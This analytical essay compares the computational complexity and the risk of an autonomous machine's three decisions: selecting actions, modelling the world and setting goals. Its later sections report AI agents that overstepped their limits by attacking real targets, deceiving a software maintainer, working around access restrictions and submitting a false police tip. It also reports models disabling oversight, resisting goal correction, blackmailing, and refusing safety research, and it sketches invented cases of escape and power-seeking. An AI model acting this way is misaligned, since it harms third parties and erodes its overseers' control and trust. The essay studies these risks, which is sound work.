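Sifakis is mainly interested in engineering difficulty. His "autonomic complexity" has five sources:

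- **Perception**: the machine's input may be ambiguous, noisy or too plentiful to interpret in time.
- **Limited observation and control**: the machine can't see or influence everything that matters.
- **Goal management**: the machine has to choose a set of compatible goals.
- **Planning**: avoiding a harmful state is simpler than getting the best possible result over an hour.
- **Adaptation**: loads change, parts fail and people attack the system.

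A chess robot has to deal only with goal management and planning, because it can see the whole board and its input is unambiguous. A driverless car has to deal with all five. The five work well as a checklist, but Sifakis gives no units for them and doesn't rank them. They also overlap. He defines goal management as finding compatible goals for which the machine can make a consistent plan, so difficult planning makes goal management difficult too.

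### Classes of computing time

Computer scientists can rank problems precisely by sorting them into classes according to how computing time grows with the size of the input.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve the problem in *polynomial time*: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its cube. |
| NP-complete | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and no problem with that property is harder. |
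| NP-hard | The problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. |
| PSPACE-complete | The problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. |
| Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer in every case. |

Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems take longer to solve than those in P. Most researchers believe they do, but *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports that the question was still open in late November. The same uncertainty applies to PSPACE, whereas undecidability results are proven.

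### Selecting actions

Solving a Markov decision process is in P if the agent always knows which state it is in. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) explains how to rewrite the Bellman equation as a *linear program*, a standard optimisation problem, here with one unknown value for each state and one inequality for each combination of state and action. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

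That doesn't make the problem quick to solve in practice. Littman and colleagues report that the methods with a polynomial guarantee were so slow that people rarely used them. A popular alternative, policy iteration, starts with any policy and keeps improving it. A version that changes the policy in only one state at a time can go through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies on some problems with N states, or about 280 trillion when N is 100, even though the problem itself can be solved in polynomial time. A version that improves every state at once needs only polynomial time for a fixed discount factor.

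The guarantee also depends on measuring the input size by the number of states. A hospital with 20 relevant yes-or-no facts has about a million states. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), one round of calculation takes roughly as many steps as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With four actions, that is over 4 trillion steps.

Classical planning describes the world with facts instead of listing every possible state. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Nothing happens by chance, and the planner has complete information. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is still PSPACE-complete, even if each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions.

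Classical planning leaves out chance but still ranks above Markov decision processes because its input describes the problem more briefly. If somebody wrote out all million states, a computer could find a plan in time polynomial in the length of that much longer input.

A plan can also be very long. Moving 20 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Bylander describes how to decide whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. The computer looks for a state that it can reach in half the steps and from which it can reach the goal in the other half, then splits each half the same way. A million steps require about 20 rounds of splitting, so the computer needs to store only about 20 states at once, though the search may still take an enormous amount of time.

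Some restrictions make planning easier. If actions have no preconditions, finding a plan is in P. If actions can make facts true but never false, the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts, and the problem is NP-complete. Researchers are still working out which restricted cases are easy, including Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

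Now suppose that the hospital robot can't tell where it is and has no deadline, and we want to know whether any plan gets it to the ward with a probability above 0.9. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that questions of this kind are undecidable, a result that *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* summarises. A longer plan may always do slightly better, and there is no general method for deciding when to stop looking.

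Either a deadline or a discount factor makes the problem manageable in principle. If the deadline is no longer than the number of states, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A discount factor lets the robot ignore the distant future and still get close to the best result. For example, if each step is worth at most 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total.

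### Choosing a world model

The easiest modelling problem is fitting a single rate, which takes one count and one division. Finding hidden structure is much harder. Suppose the hospital's lift has internal modes that the robot can't see. The robot has a record of which buttons people pressed and whether the doors opened, and its task is to find the simplest mechanism that fits the record. This mechanism is a *finite automaton*, a device that moves between a limited number of internal states in response to inputs.

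E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton with *n* states fits a given record. Finding the smallest automaton that fits is therefore NP-hard. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) points out that Gold's automata produce an output with each move between states, so his proof doesn't carry over directly to automata that only accept or reject a sequence of inputs. The problem is still NP-hard for automata of that kind.

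Assigning each moment in the record to an internal state of the lift is like colouring a map. Two moments can't share a state if the same buttons later had different effects, just as neighbouring countries can't share a colour. Using the fewest states is like using the fewest colours, a well-known NP-hard problem. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) uses this connection to prove that the problem stays NP-complete even with two possible inputs, two possible outputs and a single unbroken run, which is all the robot has if it can't reset the lift.

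Accepting a slightly larger automaton doesn't help much in the worst case. Dumitru and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Pitt and Warmuth that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding an automaton whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest possible size, such as its cube.

More data can greatly reduce the computation needed. If the record covers every sequence of button presses up to a sufficient length, a known algorithm finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time. With two buttons and up to ten presses, that means about 2,000 sequences. The amount of data the robot must collect is also a measure of complexity, so the problem becomes easier by one measure and harder by another.

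Solomonoff's prior is at the far end. A computer can keep raising its estimate of the prior by running more programs for longer, but it can't in general compute how close the estimate is.

### Setting goals

Sifakis describes goal management as choosing a "maximal subset of compatible goals". In mathematics, a set of compatible goals is maximal if no other goal can be added without a conflict. Such a set is easy to find. A robot can go down its list of goals and keep each one that doesn't conflict with those it has already kept. For 40 goals, this takes at most 780 comparisons.

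The result may be poor. Suppose guarding the pharmacy door all night clashes with every other job, while delivering medicines, collecting trays and carrying post all fit together. A robot that considers guarding first ends up with only that job. If Sifakis means the *largest* compatible set, the problem is NP-hard. Forty jobs have about a trillion combinations, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

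Both versions assume the robot already knows which jobs clash. If it has to find out by checking whether one plan can achieve a whole set of goals, each check is a classical planning problem, and so PSPACE-complete.

Choosing subgoals can be hard even when planning is easy. Bylander considers actions that each need one fact to be true and make one other fact true. A computer can quickly find a plan made of such actions, but finding the shortest plan is NP-complete. One step, such as fetching a master key, may help with several goals, and choosing the smallest set of these shared steps is hard.

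The choice of final goals can't be called the most complex decision, because it isn't a defined problem until someone supplies a criterion. A computational problem needs a definition of a correct answer, and "What should I pursue for its own sake?" doesn't have one. The difficulty depends on the criterion. "Practise whatever has the highest learning progress" can be applied with a few subtractions. "Pursue a goal that you can achieve with a probability above 0.9" is undecidable for a robot that can't tell where it is and has no deadline, because the robot would first have to solve the planning problem.

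### The ranges overlap

| Difficulty | Actions | World model | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| In P | Markov decision process with every state listed and visible | fitting one rate | a compatible set that the robot can't extend |
| NP-hard | planning when actions never make a fact false | smallest automaton that fits a record | largest compatible set |
| PSPACE-complete | classical planning | predicting whether a system described by facts and rules ever reaches a given state | checking whether one plan can achieve several goals |
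| No algorithm | planning without a deadline when the state is hidden | Solomonoff's prior | finding a goal with a high enough chance of success, under the same conditions |

The complexity of the prediction problem in the third row follows from Bylander's proof that planning is PSPACE-hard, which turns each step of a computer into an action. If the computer's next step is always determined, the planner has no real choice, and all the difficulty is in predicting where a long chain of steps leads.

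Either goals or actions can be shown to be harder, depending on the examples chosen. Complexity classes also describe the worst case, which may be rare. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. A hospital robot with six jobs can try all 64 combinations.

### Does goal-setting sit on top?

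The best argument for a ranking is that goal-setting seems to need both of the other abilities. A robot can't sensibly decide to investigate a faulty lift unless its world model includes the fault and it can do something to investigate. A thermostat, by contrast, can select actions without setting a goal.

Many engineers put the choice of tasks at the top of their designs. The control engineer Panos Antsaklis describes a spacecraft controller with three levels in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*. If the pilot wants to repair a satellite, the top level assigns the job to robot A and divides it into flying there, opening a hatch and making the repair. The middle level breaks the flight into shorter moves, including one around an obstacle. The bottom level operates the thrusters and other hardware.

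This hierarchy shows which part controls which, but the top part doesn't necessarily have the hardest problem. Choosing robot A may take only a quick comparison, while getting safely around the obstacle may take a lot of calculation. The top level also sets only subgoals, since the pilot, not the controller, decided that the satellite needed repairing.

A task that depends on another is often easier than the one it depends on. Looking up a name in an alphabetical list requires someone to have sorted it, but the lookup is much quicker than the sorting. Similarly, a robot that picks its next practice goal by learning progress needs success rates from hundreds of attempts, but the choice itself is trivial.

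Dependence does imply difficulty when a method for solving one problem would also solve a second with little extra work. The first problem is then at least as hard as the second. This is why finding a goal with a high enough chance of success is at least as hard as planning. A toy car that drives to random spots on the floor also sets its own goals, but choosing them at random doesn't solve any planning problem.

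The dependence also runs in the other direction. An agent playing an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game has to act before it can learn the rules. Goals affect models too, since a robot that delivers medicines needs to know which patients are asleep only if it must avoid waking them. The three decisions form a loop, so none ranks above the others. The argument is more convincing about the order of engineering work, because a robot that sets its own goals isn't much use until it can model its surroundings and act on them.

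### Comparing robots by their successes

Another approach is to compare whole robots by what they achieve. Goodrich and colleagues define three measures for this:

- **Behaviour potential**: all the sequences of states that the robot's algorithm can produce within a time limit, from any starting state.
- **Success potential**: those sequences that pass through a goal state.
- **Fulfilment**: the size of the success potential divided by the size of the behaviour potential.

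A thermostat whose only job is to keep a room cool can have a fulfilment of 1, if its air conditioner is powerful enough and has enough time. It always succeeds without help, but its behaviour potential is tiny because it can do very little. High fulfilment therefore indicates that a machine doesn't need help, and a large success potential indicates that it is capable.

Goodrich and colleagues compare levels of autonomy using the success potential. One robot outranks another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in at least one more.

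They tested this in a simulated grid, 17 squares by 17, with walls and narrow passages between the start and the goal. A robot could try to move in four directions but sometimes slipped and went in another. It earned 2 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for moving into a wall. They calculated the best policy for each of three robots, using different discount factors and assumptions about slipping:

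| Robot | Discount factor γ | Assumed chance of moving as intended |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| R2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| R3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Then they ran all three robots 50 times, for at most 50 steps each time, in a world where the true chance of moving as intended was 0.4. In each trial, the robots used the same random numbers so that they had roughly the same luck.

R3 had the right assumption about slipping but reached the goal only twice. With its low discount factor, the distant reward wasn't worth the risk of hitting the walls, so its best policy was mostly to stay in the open. R1 succeeded far more often than R3, but it failed in one of the two trials where R3 succeeded, so it does not outrank R3. R1 does outrank R2, because it succeeded every time R2 did.

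Goodrich and colleagues admit that this may seem counter-intuitive. It is also a weakness of the measure, because with enough trials almost any two unreliable robots become impossible to rank. Suppose, for illustration, that R1 succeeds 60 per cent of the time and R3 4 per cent, independently. In each trial there is a 1.6 per cent chance that only R3 succeeds. The chance that this happens at least once is about 55 per cent in 50 trials and over 99.9 per cent in 500. Comparing the robots' *probabilities* of success would fix this weakness, and R1 would outrank R3 if its probability were higher from every starting point.

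The measure also ranks a robot higher when it gets human help than when it works alone, because help lets it succeed more often. That is reasonable for a measure of capability but odd for a measure of autonomy.

### How many profiles can be ranked?

Similarly, some pairs of autonomy profiles cannot be ranked. One profile clearly ranks above another if its grade is at least as high for every decision and higher for at least one. This gives a partial order small enough to count.

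Three grades for each of three decisions give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles, which form 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs. One profile ranks above another if it is higher on at least one decision and lower on none. For a single decision, there are six ways to pick two grades so that the second is no lower than the first (three with equal grades and three with the second higher). For all three decisions, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. The two profiles are identical in 27 of these, so 189 pairs can be ranked. The other 162 pairs, or 46 per cent, cannot be ranked because each profile is higher than the other on at least one decision.

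The thermostat, with "fixed" for everything, ranks below all 26 other profiles. The typical coding agent, with "fixed" for goals and "constructed" for the other two, ranks above 8 profiles and below 2, and can't be compared with the remaining 16. One of those 16 is "chosen from a given set" for all three decisions, which is a reasonable profile for Sifakis's soccer robot. The two can't be compared because the soccer robot has more autonomy in setting goals, while the coding agent has more in modelling the world and selecting actions.

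### What a single score would need

Someone who insists on ranking these two has to turn the grades into numbers and weight them. Let "fixed" be 0, "chosen from a given set" 1 and "constructed" 2, and write *g*, *m* and *a* for a system's grades for goals, world model and actions. Then

score = w_G × *g* + w_M × *m* + w_A × *a*

Here w_G, w_M and w_A are the weights. Any positive weights keep the 189 clear pairs in order. They can put any one of the other 162 pairs in either order, as the coding agent and the soccer robot show:

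| Weights for goals, world model, actions | Coding agent | Soccer robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 |

Choosing equal weights is itself a judgement that one step in goals is worth exactly one step in actions. It also leaves 57 of the 162 pairs tied. The ranking also depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. If "constructed" counted as 1.4 instead of 2, the coding agent would score 2.8 and rank below the soccer robot, even with equal weights.

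Published scores have the same problem. Antsaklis defines the level of autonomy as a measure of the goals a system can achieve multiplied by a measure of the uncertainty it can handle. He applies this to the SAE driving levels, giving each level a goal score of 10. As an alternative, he divides the 10 by the amount of outside intervention the car needs.

| SAE level | Score from uncertainty | Score from intervention |
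|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

Both columns put the levels in the same order, but a level 4 car has 80 per cent of full autonomy in one and 5 per cent in the other. Antsaklis chose both sets of numbers by hand. The difference would matter if anyone added the score to a score for something else.

Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, use a more elaborate formula:

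autonomy = I × (1 − e^(−C/λ))

I is the system's independence, the share of interactions in a task that the system starts itself. C is the complexity of the task, and λ is a benchmark for the most complex task that current technology can manage. For a coffee machine that starts 72 per cent of the interactions, weighted by duration, Beernaert and colleagues set C to 0.5 and λ to 1, which gives an autonomy of 28 per cent. If C is 1, autonomy rises to 46 per cent, and they acknowledge that they judged C subjectively. The score also falls as technology improves. If λ doubles and C stays at 0.5, the same machine scores 16 per cent.

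The three decisions can't be weighted by complexity because their computing times overlap, so the weights have to depend on the purpose of the score. A hospital buying a robot to save staff time could weight each decision by the hours its staff now spend on it, which might make route planning count for far more than the choice of goals. A research group studying how machines develop new interests could reasonably give the choice of goals far more weight than route planning.

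## Can the three be ranked by risk?

A toaster and a land mine have the same autonomy profile, "fixed" for all three decisions. Scharre points out that both use very simple mechanical switches and that no human is in the loop once either is active. The mine is still far more dangerous, yet in the partial order of profiles it ranks below any AI agent that can choose which web page to read.

Nobody can rank the three decisions by risk without knowing what the machine is for. Among machines that do similar work, setting goals is the most dangerous decision to hand over if mistakes about goals stay hidden for a long time, or if the machine can stop people from correcting them. Otherwise, a false model of the world or a single bad action can easily do more harm.

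### Likelihood, harm and time

The risk from a type of error depends on how likely the error is, how much harm it does and how long it lasts before somebody catches it. A simple formula combines them:

expected harm = P × *c* × *n*

*P* is the probability that the error occurs, *c* is the harm from each decision it affects, and *n* is the number of decisions it affects before somebody stops it.

The number *n* depends on the machine's speed as well as the delay. In an hour the hospital robot might make six deliveries, while a trading program can send millions of orders. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in a few minutes, after an automated trade interacted with high-frequency trading programs too fast for people to intervene. Scharre described this "flash crash" in a speech at a United Nations meeting on weapons (CNAS, 2015) and warned that autonomous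 weapons could start a "flash war" in a similar way.

Catching an error quickly doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible. For the mine, *n* is 1 and *c* is a person's life.

A hospital deciding whether to hand a decision to a robot also needs the same figure for the person who would otherwise make it. If porters take a wrong turning on one trip in 50 and the robot does so on one trip in 100, letting the robot choose the route lowers the risk.

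### The case for putting goals first

A wrong goal misdirects every later decision. If the hospital robot has the wrong value of *p*, it takes a slow route on some trips but still brings the medicines to the ward. If its goal is to drop off as many parcels as possible, whether or not anyone needs them, a better map only helps it do the wrong thing faster, much as skilful play did for the boat in *CoastRunners*.

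Wrong goals are also harder for the machine to detect. A robot that expects a blockage on 5 per cent of trips and meets one on 30 per cent has evidence that its model is false. A robot with the wrong goal gets no such evidence, because its plans work, so someone else has to notice that the result is unwanted.

A capable agent may then resist correction of its goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has. This would increase *n*. But it would usually welcome a correction to its world model, since accurate beliefs help with almost any goal.

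Gaining resources also helps with many different goals. A robot trying to make more deliveries and one trying to disturb fewer patients could both use a spare battery and priority in the lifts, though a robot whose only goal is to deliver one parcel by noon and then switch off would have little use for the battery. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that very capable agents will pursue it. The second claim is harder to defend, because it also depends on what the agent would have to give up and how consistently it plans.

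Joseph Carlsmith developed this worry into a detailed argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research and strategy, make plans based on models of the world, and understand what power would do for them. He argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that it will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. In the worst case he describes, these systems permanently disempower humanity.

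In Carlsmith's argument, the danger starts with the systems' objectives, but it becomes catastrophic only because the systems also model the world and plan well. A machine with a terrible goal and a poor model of the world is much less of a threat. The machine also doesn't have to choose a goal for that goal to cause trouble, since people gave the boat its goal.

These arguments therefore show that wrong goals are dangerous, but not that it is dangerous to let machines set goals. Letting them do so adds risk if they choose worse goals than people would, or if nobody reviews a goal before the machine acts on it. The second can easily happen, because a goal that a machine forms while unattended may exist only in its working memory, whereas an engineer can reread a goal that someone wrote down.

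### Two papers against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, conclude that the more control a user gives up to an AI agent, the more risks arise. Their scale has five levels:

| Level | What the AI model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | nothing that affects what the program does next |
| Router | which of two paths the program takes |
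| Tool call | which tool to use, and with what settings |
| Multi-step agent | which steps to take, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | what new code to write and run |

These are levels of autonomy in selecting actions. Even at the highest level, the model writes code in response to a user's request, so the user still sets the goal.

Mitchell and colleagues examined how rising autonomy affects 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness. They found growing risks to values including safety, privacy and security, and both risks and benefits for others, such as efficiency. They drew on research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, so their conclusion is a reasoned judgement rather than a measurement of accident rates.

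The paper's most convincing argument is about security. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can create breaches that no developer foresaw. Letting an agent construct actions, rather than choose them from a given set, therefore adds risk even if its goal never changes.

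*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) treats setting goals as the riskiest of the three. It uses Bernard Zeigler's three-level scale from 1990, whose levels roughly match selecting actions, modelling the world and setting goals. A level 1 system achieves objectives that someone has set, a level 2 system adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. The paper opposes level 3 without "responsible human oversight", mainly because an AI might replace the goal people gave it with one that harms humanity.

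But they also write that level 2 autonomous weapons without such oversight are enough to pose an existential threat. If so, a machine can pose the most severe kind of risk without setting its own goals. Several of their 12 arguments, including those about biased decisions, job losses and people's blind trust in AI, also apply to systems with fixed goals.

Adewumi and colleagues' evidence that AI systems already change their goals is weaker than it looks. They cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models tried to disable oversight, but they acknowledge that this happened when the researchers had strongly nudged the models to pursue a goal. Those models were holding on to an assigned goal, not developing a new one. Adewumi and colleagues also cite OECD figures, based on media reports, in which AI incidents rose from under 100 to over 600 after early 2023. The figures don't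 separate errors about goals from other errors, and much of the rise may be because more people had started to use AI.

### Danger without self-chosen goals

A system with little autonomy about goals can still do terrible things. Consider four imaginary cases:

- **The trader.** A financial firm tells a program to make money with a fixed budget. The program has access to the firm's data and finds that its best strategies exploit customers' orders and inside information. Staff check its trades occasionally but don't notice that it is breaking the law.
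- **The kidnap plan.** A criminal group asks an AI to plan a kidnapping and to keep the project secret. The AI tests the plan on a stranger without telling the group. The group then loses interest and shuts the AI down, leaving the stranger locked in a room that nobody knows about.
- **The escaped copy.** Safety testers ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself. It copies itself out of the laboratory, works out what an autonomous AI would be expected to do, and starts to hide and gather resources.
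- **The free agent.** Developers tell a system to choose its own goals. It picks harmless-sounding ones, such as earning money and making its parts more reliable, and ends up controlling most of the world's capital.

A less agentic system is not always safer. All four systems follow their instructions. The trader has the least freedom over its goals, yet it could go on causing harm for years. The kidnap planner has much less freedom than the free agent, but it leaves somebody to die.

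But the free agent also does the most damage, and the escaped copy probably comes next, so the cases don't show that autonomy about goals is harmless. All four cases are invented, so they show which combinations are possible but not which are common.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a case in which a false model of the world could have led to catastrophe under an ordinary goal. In 1980, US computer systems wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. The systems had a reasonable purpose, which was to warn of an attack, but their picture of the world was wrong. If a machine with the same picture had been able to launch missiles, it could have started a nuclear war with a single action.

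### An invented example

The hospital robot shows how easily the risk ranking can change. Suppose it makes 1,000 deliveries (all figures here are invented) and can go wrong in three ways. It may make isolated slips, such as dropping a parcel, have a false model of one part of the building, which affects only deliveries there, or have the wrong goal, which affects everything it does.

| Error | Probability | Deliveries affected | Cost of each | Expected cost |
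|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action slips | 1 in 100 on each delivery | about 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong model | 5% | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong goal, if nobody notices | 1% | 1,000 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong goal, if staff notice after 100 deliveries | 1% | 100 | 3 | 3 |

The wrong goal has by far the highest expected cost of the three if nobody notices it. If staff notice it after 100 deliveries, it has the lowest, even though its likelihood and the cost of each affected delivery are unchanged.

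The expected cost of the wrong goal is 0.01 × 3 × *n*, or 0.03*n*. It exceeds the cost of the wrong model after 200 deliveries and the cost of the slips after about 333. At 40 deliveries a night, staff have five nights to catch the wrong goal before it stops being the smallest of the three risks, and a little over eight before it becomes the largest.

Averages also hide how much the costs can vary. The slips will almost certainly cost between 4 and 18 in total. The wrong goal has a 99% chance of costing nothing and a 1% chance of costing 3,000 unless somebody notices it. A hospital that could absorb a steady loss but not a disaster might reasonably worry more about the wrong goal even if its expected cost were lower.

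Selecting actions can be the riskiest of the three when a slip causes irreversible harm. Suppose one slip in 1,000 gives a patient the wrong medicine, at a cost of 5,000 that noticing the slip afterwards doesn't reduce. With about 10 slips expected, this adds 10 × 0.001 × 5,000 = 50 to their expected cost, bringing the total to about 60, twice the cost of the unnoticed wrong goal.

The wrong model can also rank as the largest risk. If the model were wrong about which medicines need refrigeration, and each of the 60 affected deliveries cost 15 instead of 2, its expected cost would be 0.05 × 60 × 15 = 45. With the other figures in the table unchanged, that would be more than the expected cost of either the slips or the goal.

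### Uber: a missing possibility

Real accidents are harder to sort because investigators don't usually divide causes into goals, models and actions. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

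Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it ignored its record of how she had been moving, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. This was mainly a failure of the world model, since the car detected something in the road but did not correctly identify it or predict what it would do next.

The car's rule for action made matters worse. When the software detected an emergency, only 1.2 seconds before the collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent unnecessary emergency stops, so people, not the car, had decided how to weigh comfort and smooth driving against the chance of a real emergency.

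The NTSB identified the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, rather than the model or the braking rule. It listed Uber's inadequate safety practices among the contributing factors. In the formula, the operator was meant to keep *n* at zero. Whether people call the crash a failure of modelling or of supervision depends partly on which of the two they expected to work.

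### Knight Capital: an action nobody stopped

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss to a software update. A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and on that server a setting in the update activated an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier.

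The old function was supposed to send small orders to the market until it had filled a customer's larger order. But engineers had since moved the code that stopped it, so it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

This looks like a failure of action selection, because the program repeated an action that no longer served its purpose. It could also count as a failure of the world model, since the program didn't register that it had already filled the orders. Action selection fits better because Knight's monitoring system did show the growing positions, but no rule used that information to stop the trading.

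People also prolonged the error. Automated emails had mentioned a problem before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too.

### AI agents that went beyond their tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a more ambiguous failure in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally prevent misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software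 project and to deceive the person responsible for the project. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports this behaviour in nine of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to the institute, the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, so deception was a subgoal it set itself. On this account, the final goal stayed the same, and the failure lay in the choice of subgoals and actions.

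A false world model may have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside its limits. But the institute notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The agent may also have thought the people weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

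If a false belief had been the main cause, the model should rarely have attacked in cases where, when asked, it could tell that real people would be harmed. Its reasoning about simulations therefore looks more like an excuse than a cause, though it may have judged the situation differently during the task than when asked directly.

That leaves a choice between bad action selection and a bad objective, and the decision formula isn't enough to decide between them. If an agent has a true model, plans well and still harms a stranger, either its *u* gives too little weight to the stranger or somebody should have removed the harmful action from Π. Training may have given Mythos 5 a goal closer to "solve the challenge" than to "solve the challenge without hurting anyone". That would be a fault in its goal, but Mythos 5 would not have set the goal itself.

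The institute's planned remedies address several parts of the problem. Tighter limits on internet access reduce the available actions. Checks that every task has a permitted solution prevent one kind of false belief. Monitoring during the test should let somebody intervene sooner. In July the institute's security team noticed the unsanctioned behaviour three days after it began, then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

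### Other incidents at Anthropic

A false belief supplied by people played a larger part in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude models taking part in cybersecurity exercises had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an earlier scan and found no other cases as severe.

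Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. These incidents are mostly failures of action selection, since the agents used means that nobody had approved.

One of these incidents comes closer to goal-setting. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model itself had come up with the task of sending a tip, so its grade for short-term goals was "constructed". But people had asked it to invent tasks, and they had apparently not excluded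 pages where a made-up answer could mislead somebody.

Knight Capital's error lasted 45 minutes and nearly destroyed the company. The false tip did little damage, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. A similar delay after a more harmful action could have been very serious.

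### Has a machine's own final goal ever caused an accident?

| Case | Decision that most clearly failed | Other explanation | Who supplied the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False missile alarm, 1980 | world model | none needed | people |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | actions | the program didn't know the orders were complete | people |
| Uber, 2018 | world model | delayed braking; distracted operator | people |
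| AISI's test, 2026 | actions and subgoals | false beliefs; an objective that gave harm too little weight | people, through the task and training |
| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | world model | agents may have ignored signs that the internet was real | people |
| False police tip, 2026 | subgoals and actions | poorly limited instructions | people |

Neither these cases nor any well-documented accident elsewhere clearly came from a final goal that the machine had chosen for itself. The nearest evidence comes from tests. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes case studies in which a model pursued a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. In earlier scenarios, models took harmful actions involving blackmail and corporate espionage. These tests show that a model can act against its instructions,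 but not that it chose its motivation, which it may have picked up in training.

Behaviour that seems to reveal a motive may instead come from a mistaken belief. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses Claude models that were less willing to help with some kinds of safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation in AI. The models seemed to be protecting themselves. When Anthropic investigated similar behaviour in a later model, it found that the model may have mistaken the request for a "jailbreak", an attempt to trick it into misbehaving. If that is right, the failure was in its world model, and training it to care less about its survival would not have fixed the problem.

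### Why past accidents are a poor guide

The absence of accidents from self-chosen final goals is weak evidence that such goals are safe, because hardly any machines have been free to choose them. If 300 comparable machines had each run for a year without an accident, an observer could be 95 per cent confident that the yearly accident rate was below about 1 per cent. Machines that set their own final goals have run for close to zero machine-years, too few to show whether their accident rate is low or high.

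The existing record also reflects which errors people can find. A car crash or a $460 million loss is obvious, but a slightly wrong goal that leads to slightly worse decisions for years might never appear in an accident report. Developers discover many incidents with AI agents only by searching their own transcripts.

Capability also changes the calculation. A weak agent with a bad goal usually fails, and people correct it. A stronger one might hide the problem or act faster than anyone could respond, so *c* and *n* could both grow while P stayed the same. Experience with weak agents would then lead people to underestimate the risk from goals. Greater capability could also reduce risk, since a system that understands people better should make fewer mistakes about what they want.

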